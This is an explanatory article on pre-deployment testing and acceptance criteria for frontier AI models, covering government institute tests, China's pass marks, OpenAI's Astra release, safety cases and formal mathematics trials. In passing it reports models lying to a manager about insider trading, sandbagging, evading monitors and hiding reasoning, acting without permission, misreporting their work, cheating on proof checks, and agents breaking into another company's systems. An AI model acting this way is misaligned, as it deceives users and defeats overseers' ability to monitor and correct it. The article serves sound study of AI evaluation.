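# Pre-deployment testing and acceptance evaluation of frontier AI systems

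## What is tested before an AI model is released

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to outside users. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators all do it, mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Testers try to find out what a new model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the protections against misuse hold. Many of these tests are done for research and are not used to make decisions. A test becomes an acceptance evaluation when someone compares its result with a stated criterion to decide whether or on what terms to release the model. It is far from settled whether the tests that attract the most attention are a good basis for that decision.

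### The model and the product around it

Testing is necessary because nobody designs a model's abilities one by one. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first pre-train a neural network for weeks or months, running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through it and adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when it makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating between training and testing until it meets their specifications. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and many of them can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

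A model is only one part of the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful requests are part of the system, as is scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps as an "agent". Testers also build software like this for their tests, where it is usually called a harness.

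A test result therefore applies to a model and its harness together. As the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in *Safety first?*, the government institutes mostly test models rather than the products that companies build from them. The results can mislead in either direction, because a product's filters may stop something the bare model would do, and good scaffolding may bring out abilities that a plain test misses. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best outside scaffolding in late 2024 raised the average success rate on one set of software-engineering problems by almost 40%.

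### The order of a test campaign

Campaigns differ between companies and their steps overlap, but most follow roughly the same order. They begin before the model is finished, with testers working on intermediate versions saved during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots and others from the final one. Starting early gives testers more time, but the version they test may differ from the one that users get.

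Automated tests usually come first because they are cheap and cover a wide range of material. Some are sets of questions, often with a second model grading the answers and a human checking the grades. Others are agent tasks, in which the harness (the software that runs the test) sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes an action, which the harness turns into a command and runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The harness adds the output to the record and repeats the process until the model succeeds or reaches a limit on time or steps. The UK institute and its American counterpart at the time, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), worked this way in 2024. Their technical report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), also describes how staff prepared the tests. They ran them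 on a small development set, checked the results for faults that might limit the model's performance, and fixed prompts and environments before running the full set.

The next step is red teaming, in which people try to provoke failures by hand. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes automated tests as "broad but shallow" tools whose results help human experts decide what to probe. The experts then explore what the model can do in their field and try to break its protections.

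Outside testers often examine a model for a limited period before release. For the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) and METR, an independent evaluator. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that UK AISI probably had only shallow access to an earlier version of that model, and that testers with shallow access may miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, eventually find. The claim about access is a guess based on what Anthropic did not mention. But the worry about missed abilities is sound, and both institutes share it. They expected users to discover techniques that their own short test period had missed.

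Testers also attack the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and access limits that are supposed to stop misuse. Much of this work is the search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes internal and external jailbreak testing, new rounds of automated attacks, and regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work.

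After testing, the company decides whether to release the model, withhold it, or release it with added safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with Astra, which it judged to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own policy. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the restrictions that came with the release.

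The developer reports the tests in a system card, which it publishes with the model. System cards contain a good deal of argument as well as scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic starts its argument by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new properties of concern.

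### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best performance from it. UK AISI, for example, gives models software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The most advanced models completed fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody tells it to misbehave. In an early example, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers made the model aware that insider trading is illegal, sent it messages about looming bankruptcy, and had a "colleague" pass on a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and when its "manager" asked about inside information, it frequently denied having any. UK AISI, which showed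 this work to politicians in 2023, warned that a single staged example does not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

Sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, illustrates the difference between testing for a capability and testing for a propensity. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, which is a capability, but it had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, which would be a propensity. A developer who read only the capability result might worry too much, but without it they might not realise that models already had the ability.

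Safeguard tests measure how hard the developer has made it to misuse the model deliberately. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak when they tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. This single method worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but safeguards can still be useful. For some types of request, one model took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as another, though the two were released only six months apart.

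### Acceptance testing in older engineering

The idea of an acceptance test comes from engineering, where buyer and builder have to agree on when a product is good enough to hand over. Spaceflight engineers distinguish qualification from acceptance. Qualification formally proves that a design meets every requirement in its specification, with margin for factors such as manufacturing tolerances and wear. Engineers commonly qualify a design by testing hardware set aside for the purpose. Acceptance comes later and shows that a particular unit, such as a satellite built to the qualified design, is free of workmanship defects and performs as agreed. If the unit departs from the design, for example because of a scratch or a loose tolerance, engineers have to record the departure and may have to show by analysis that the unit is still usable.

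Software buyers similarly fix the test cases, data and expected results beforehand, run the tests, and compare the number of failures with a threshold. They can then accept the product, reject it, or accept it on conditions that both sides agreed in advance. Armed forces also want to know whether a system works in use. In NATO forces, the last step before a new system enters service is an operational evaluation. An agency acting for the customer runs it to a fixed plan, modelled on how the forces will operate the equipment.

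Several of these habits carry over to AI models fairly easily. A developer can write down its criterion before seeing the results, test the version it plans to release, and have someone else run the test. The restrictions on Astra are a form of conditional acceptance. Spaceflight engineers may also qualify an item partly by its similarity to one that has already passed, and Anthropic argues similarly when it compares Opus 5 with Fable 5.

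The distinction between testing a design and testing each unit built from it applies poorly to AI models. Every copy of a model's weights is the same file, so there is little workmanship to inspect, although the hardware, configuration and serving software can vary between installations. Further training changes the model itself and is more like a new design than a defect in one unit. Most pre-deployment testing therefore resembles qualification, the testing of a design, and the developer has to repeat at least part of it for each version.

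Yet qualification requires a complete specification, and a general-purpose model has none. People use it for tasks that nobody listed, and the developer cannot work out from a design document how it will respond. Testers therefore use partial lists, mostly of things the model should be unable or unwilling to do. A model can pass every item and still cause harm that nobody thought to test for. Testers also cannot simply copy the conditions of real use, as an operational evaluation tries to do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment.

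The military test also depends on a customer who can refuse delivery. A government institute that tests a company's model may lack that power. In 2024, UK AISI described itself as a secondary check rather than a regulator, and left the release decision to the company.

### The first government tests

Government testing of frontier models grew out of the AI Safety Summit, held by the UK at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (AI Safety Summit, 2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with the main AI companies, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models and acknowledged that models should be tested before and after deployment. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute there. The institute had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024, as its chair, Ian Hogarth (2024),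 announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. It signed an agreement with US AISI in April to test models jointly and published its first results in May, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

The first joint results, published on 19 November 2024, covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. The institutes ran separate tests in four domains (biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards) and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. In biology, the model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions but sometimes scored above them when it had access to bioinformatics tools, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from NIST, the US standards agency that housed US AISI. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most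 of the American tests, and the British testers routinely got past them too.

In the second round, the institutes tested OpenAI's o1, which went on sale on 5 December 2024, and published their results on 18 December. The tests covered the same domains as the first round, except safeguards. Experts from the National Security Agency and other US agencies helped, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The table gives the main scores from NIST's two summaries, each with the score of the best comparison model.

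| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering, success rate | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning, success rate | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

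The gap between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40. The o1 figure of 45% counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded; the average for single attempts was 35% (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Scores from the two rounds are also not directly comparable. NIST lists the upgraded Claude among the models compared with o1, and the best of those models scored 49% at improving a machine-learning model. The upgraded Claude had scored 57% on the same task a month earlier. Either the institutes left Claude out of that test, the set-up had changed, or chance played a large part.

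Neither round was an acceptance evaluation. The institutes set no pass mark, and in both technical reports they warned readers against taking the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The early version of o1 that they received had faults in calling tools and formatting output, and the testers had to adjust their harness to help it recover from errors. Those faults may partly explain its low score in software engineering. The version also lacked some protections OpenAI planned for the public release, and US AISI and UK AISI made no claims about how any other version of o1 would perform.

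## Acceptance criteria and the decision to release

An acceptance evaluation settles beforehand what a result will decide, which the joint British and American tests of 2024 did not do. It has four parts. The criterion is the property being judged, such as how often a model gives dangerous answers, and the threshold is the level that separates a pass from a fail. The other two parts are someone with the authority to decide and a consequence for falling short, such as a delay, extra safeguards or no release.

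An organisation that sets its acceptance criteria last can choose ones that its product already meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual process in international standards, in which the organisation sets the criteria first. It then identifies the risks, works out how likely and how severe they are, compares the results with the criteria, and reduces any risk that is too high until it meets them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety practices for frontier AI often fit this process badly and may even undermine it.

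Most large AI developers have written down some criteria of their own, in documents known as frontier safety policies or frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, a developer piloted the first policy that September, and twelve now exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that such a policy pair a risk threshold, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, with a safeguard threshold, such as the share of attempted misuse that the safeguards block. If a model reached the risk threshold, its safeguards would have to reach theirs, and if they could not, the company would pause development or deployment.

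The acceptance criteria used for AI systems include numerical pass marks, capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, and written arguments that a system is safe enough.

### China's pass marks

Chinese standards bodies have published pass marks for generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots. The current text is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity.

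The main criterion is that at least 90% of a model's answers contain none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy matters most, such as medical information.

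An appendix explains how to test this. The service provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. It must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 and judge the answers with software, such as keyword searches. The model must score at least 90% on both tests.

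Two smaller question banks test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without the second bank, a model could do well by refusing every sensitive question.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the smallest sample |
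|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of listed risks | 100 in each |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

A model that misses any one of these marks is non-compliant on output safety. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a filter.

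This is the clearest example of a stated threshold in AI testing, but it has weaknesses. Because the 90% is an average over all the risks, a model tested on 2,000 questions, with 50 on each political risk, could give bad answers to every question on three of those risks and still score 92.5%. Providers also write their own questions, so 90% may be much easier to reach at one company than at another.

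It is also less clear who decides and what happens to a service that fails. Under the 2024 document, a provider could assess the service itself or hire an outside agency, and it submitted the report when it registered the service with the authorities. The people responsible for the organisation, the safety assessment and the legal assessment had to sign an in-house report. If the service failed some provisions, the report had to conclude that it "partially met" the requirements, and the provider could describe how it planned to meet the rest. TC260 did not say that such a service had to stay off the market. It offered the document to the oversight department as a reference for judging safety.

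The 2025 standard is looser in one respect. TC260 had required the sample sizes and refusal rates, but the 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark in its main body and moves the other figures to an appendix labelled "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

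The pass marks also leave out the dangers that most concern the makers of frontier models. TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it did not name any of these among the 31 risks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's policy for such dangers is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are in fields such as cybersecurity. A model that reaches a high level needs stronger safeguards, but OpenAI may still release it once it judges them sufficient. In February 2026, the company released its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity, which is one level below "Critical".

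OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make a model Critical. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is that it can devise new kinds of attack on well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

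On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach this level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause both to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August.

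OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

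OpenAI reached its conclusion by judging all the evidence together rather than relying on a single score. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many", and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The definition's vagueness does little harm when it leads to caution, because a false alarm mainly causes delay and unnecessary safeguards.

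The judgement about safeguards is more worrying, because a mistake there could give attackers a dangerous ability. OpenAI said it had to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. In jailbreak tests of its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also cited tests in which Astra kept to its limits more reliably than Sol. It announced its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" while a new round of red-teaming was still under way.

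The improvement in refusals is large, but the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The system has other safeguards, including classifiers that look for signs of misuse, so 91.5% is not the success rate of the whole system. OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the combined safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions. A small group of testers had access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted against the release. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of bad behaviour, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When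 testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected.

The release depended on monitoring as one of its safeguards. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but the company had not published a minimum level of monitorability for release, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was.

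OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes a safety review that a model needs before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to outside users. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both groups belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

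Vague thresholds are common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies actually do. OpenAI did delay Astra, but its framework gave outsiders little basis for predicting when the delay would end.

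### Safety cases

A safety case instead requires the developer to explain why its evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that a model is safe enough for public release, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

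Stelling and colleagues list the usual safety arguments for frontier AI models. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

Astra is an example of how the parts of such a case would fit together. Once OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. It would have needed the argument from controls to deal with malicious users, since they can trick even a well-behaved model into doing harm. For unauthorised actions by Astra itself, OpenAI could have combined that argument with evidence that Astra was unlikely to attempt any. The decline in monitorability would then have been a weakness in a particular part of the case, and OpenAI would have had to explain why the rest still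 held.

The main advantage of a safety case over a list of test results is that it shows which claims depend on which tests, so a reviewer can challenge each step. It also suits models for which nobody can write a complete specification, because the developer can add arguments about a new danger without waiting for a standard test.

The disadvantage of a safety case is that the developer writes it and usually wants it to succeed. A skilful author can find a reason to discount almost any bad result, whereas a model that scores 89% against a pass mark of 90% has failed. A safety case therefore works as an acceptance evaluation only if a reviewer can reject it and the developer has to respect the rejection. Someone also has to decide how strong the argument must be, which is again a choice of threshold, though a less visible one.

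On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration. The company doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each new level of ability. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

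The proposal concerned training, not release. That makes sense after the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents OpenAI was running for its own tests caused the harm. A release decision comes too late to prevent that sort of accident. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced.

### Models held back or withdrawn

Developers rarely withhold a finished model, but in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She also said it was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes tried to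 use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

The standard in this case seems to have been the previous model. This is practical because the developer can run the same tests on both models and does not have to decide how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. But if GPT-6 Astra was already too deceptive, a successor that matched it would be too. The comparison is also of little use for assessing a new ability, since the older model may have a safe record only because it could not do the dangerous thing.

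Safety and ordinary product quality are hard to separate in this decision, because a model that misreports its own work is both a safety risk and a poor product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Holding the model back was also easier because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. The decision shows that OpenAI will refuse to release a model that is worse than the one it already sells. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a more dangerous but much more useful model.

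Some problems appear only after people start using a model. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access to a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

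Withdrawing a model from the public is more disruptive, because customers may have built it into their own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, was suspended for about 18 days after its launch in June 2026. Withdrawal needs the same four parts as release. It should be clear in advance which findings would take the model offline and who can give the order. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends planning for withdrawal where harm could be widespread and difficult to reverse. It calls for developers to remain able to hand control to humans, reduce the model's functions, return to an earlier version or shut the model down.

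### Whether a test needs a failing result

On a strict view, a test is an acceptance test only if the developer states in advance what result would count as failing. If the developer would have released the model whatever the result, the test played no part in the decision and cannot justify it. If the developer chooses the threshold after seeing the result, it can choose one the model has already met. On this view, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was useful information about the model but did not amount to passing an acceptance test.

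The case of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to contradict this. OpenAI had not told the public how much deception would stop a release, but it stopped this one because of the test results. It may have had an internal threshold. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had a "blocking" alignment evaluation before employees could use such models, which implies that some results would prevent that use. Or perhaps senior staff looked at the results and decided they were bad enough to stop the release.

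The strict view is therefore too strong as a claim about what tests can do inside a company, but more convincing as a claim about what outsiders can learn from them. A refusal is fairly easy to interpret even without a published threshold, because the company has given up something it wanted. An approval is harder to interpret, because the company had good commercial reasons to release the model anyway and the public cannot tell whether a worse result would have changed the decision. Since most decisions are approvals, and approvals expose people to risk, the lack of a published threshold is a serious weakness.

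A published threshold works only if it measures the right danger and someone is willing to act on the result. China's pass marks meet the strict view's demand for a stated failing result, but a model could reach them all and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

### Thresholds that go out of date

The best argument against fixed thresholds is that AI changes too quickly for them. Old test material may end up in training data, so OpenAI made a new version of ExploitBench from more recent flaws. The company's tests on shorter tasks also missed problems that appeared when a model worked for a long time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had admitted its safety rulebook was out of date and had begun rewriting it. A company that had promised to rely only on its old tests would have been less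 safe.

This is a good reason to let the company change its tests, but not a reason to let it change everything else. China's standard requires providers to update their questions every month, while the 90% mark stays the same. A developer could similarly commit to a level of protection and replace the tests that measure it as they go out of date.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, provides evidence for both sides. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

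Those who favour flexibility can point out that the old pledge might have done little good, because if a careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most advanced models may come from less careful companies. A policy that nobody expects to follow is also worse than a weaker one that people take seriously, and it was more honest of Anthropic to change the pledge than to ignore it.

But Anthropic changed the consequence of falling short of the pledge, rather than correcting an outdated test. Under the new rule, Anthropic could pause development of a model with inadequate safeguards when it is well ahead of its competitors, but continue developing the same model with the same safeguards when it is not, even though the risk to the public would be the same. Before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned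 that this could lead the whole industry to lower its standards together. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from sensible revision when companies published no record of changes and reasons.

A developer can set its acceptance criteria for one model before testing starts and wait until that model has been assessed to revise them for the next. This would let it learn from experience without changing the standard to suit a result. The World Internet Conference supports thresholds set in advance for the most serious and least reversible dangers, and accepts routine oversight and periodic review for many others. That division seems sensible, since a company can correct a chatbot's rude answers after release but cannot recall an attack method once it has spread.

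Law may eventually make such commitments harder to drop. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation. Because a promise to pause "as appropriate" is very difficult to break, the law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

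## Public demonstrations and formal trials

Even a clear acceptance criterion is of little use if the developer has poor evidence about its model. Much of the best-known evidence about AI comes from demonstrations, in which someone shows that a system can do something under conditions they chose. Formal trials are stricter because the testers fix the protocol in advance and count every attempt, and the scoring does not depend on the party whose system they are testing.

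### What one success proves

A single success proves that a system can do a task, however often it failed before. A model that writes a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture, for example, can prove at least one. But selected successes don't show how often the system fails. Suppose one company runs its model 500 times on a task, succeeds five times, and publishes only the successes. Another company runs its model five times and succeeds every time. The public sees five successes in both cases, although one model failed 99% of the time and the other has not failed yet. Publishing more successes would not help, since the first company could probably get another five from another 500 runs.

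Demonstrations are much better evidence of danger than of safety. One real example is enough to show that a model can break into a well-protected computer. Showing that a model is safe requires evidence that it will not do harmful things, or will do them only very rarely, for many users over a long time. A model that refuses 20 dangerous requests in a row in a company's demonstration might still agree to the next one, or to one of the same 20 in different words.

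When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts needed only one universal jailbreak to show that the model's cyber safeguards could fail. If they had found none, they would have learned only that the safeguards withstood those experts for the length of the test. Similarly, Astra's successful attacks on one browser and one operating system were reasonable grounds for treating it as dangerous, but if it had failed on both, that would have been only weak evidence that it was harmless.

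Testers still have to check that a demonstration of danger is genuine, because the model may have copied a solution from its training data, or a skilled person may have guided it through the difficult parts. How often the model succeeds also matters once testers know the ability exists. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts is a serious problem if attempts take few resources and nobody notices the failures, but much less serious if each attempt takes a lot of resources or sets off an alarm.

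### What makes a trial formal

Mathematics is a good field for comparing demonstrations with trials, because AI companies announced solutions to several open problems in 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in a lecture that year that most of this evidence was not gathered under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list his objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. It is also unclear how much human mathematicians helped and how much of each solution was already in the literature. The paper adds that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

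They responded by building a formal trial for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. It consists of 68 open conjectures from the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose these 68 from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He wanted problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a human had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

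Fixing the protocol in advance stops testers from changing the test after they see the results. Bloom chose his problems before the scored runs, so nobody could quietly drop the ones that the models failed. The protocol also requires every model to work in the same harness, with no internet access or human guidance, so that its answers are clearly its own work.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. This fixed budget stops a company from raising its score by spending more on computing. Because the limit is public, readers can compare the models fairly and estimate what a success costs.

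Calculating a success rate requires counting every attempt. Epoch AI reports a result for all 68 conjectures, including failures that a company would have no reason to announce.

An independent program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, decides whether each proof is valid, which prevents generous marking. Its designers also expected some models to cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, so Comparator checks that every definition matches a trusted copy. Human experts can mark the proofs when a problem does not suit Lean. In the second round of another project, First Proof, thirty referees assessed 39 proofs by AI systems in a double-blind process. They could judge novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but their judgements were subjective, and the organisers would have to repeat the process for each new system.

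These four features do not address contamination, which occurs when the solution is in a model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided it by choosing open problems, which had no known solutions. This protection will weaken as people publish solutions and train later models on them.

### GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems

Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra, two older OpenAI models and two Claude models on 68 conjectures. Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about how many colours an infinite network needs, at a cost of $218. It proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, at a cost of $247.

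In the same run, Astra disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this result because it cost $405 at Astra's real prices, which was over the limit. OpenAI had not yet published those prices during the run, so the harness used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Applying the real prices afterward was an imperfect correction, because Astra had planned its work around an incorrect budget display and might have worked differently with a correct one. But Adamczewski and Bloom were right to exclude the result, even though it was the most historic of the run, because a budget does not limit anything if testers can relax it for an impressive success.

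Epoch AI made extra attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once across all attempts, including the scored run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
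| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in about 7% of attempts, or 14 of 192. The table shows a higher rate, 14 of 20, because it lists only the problems that Astra solved at least once. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, and all of them failed.

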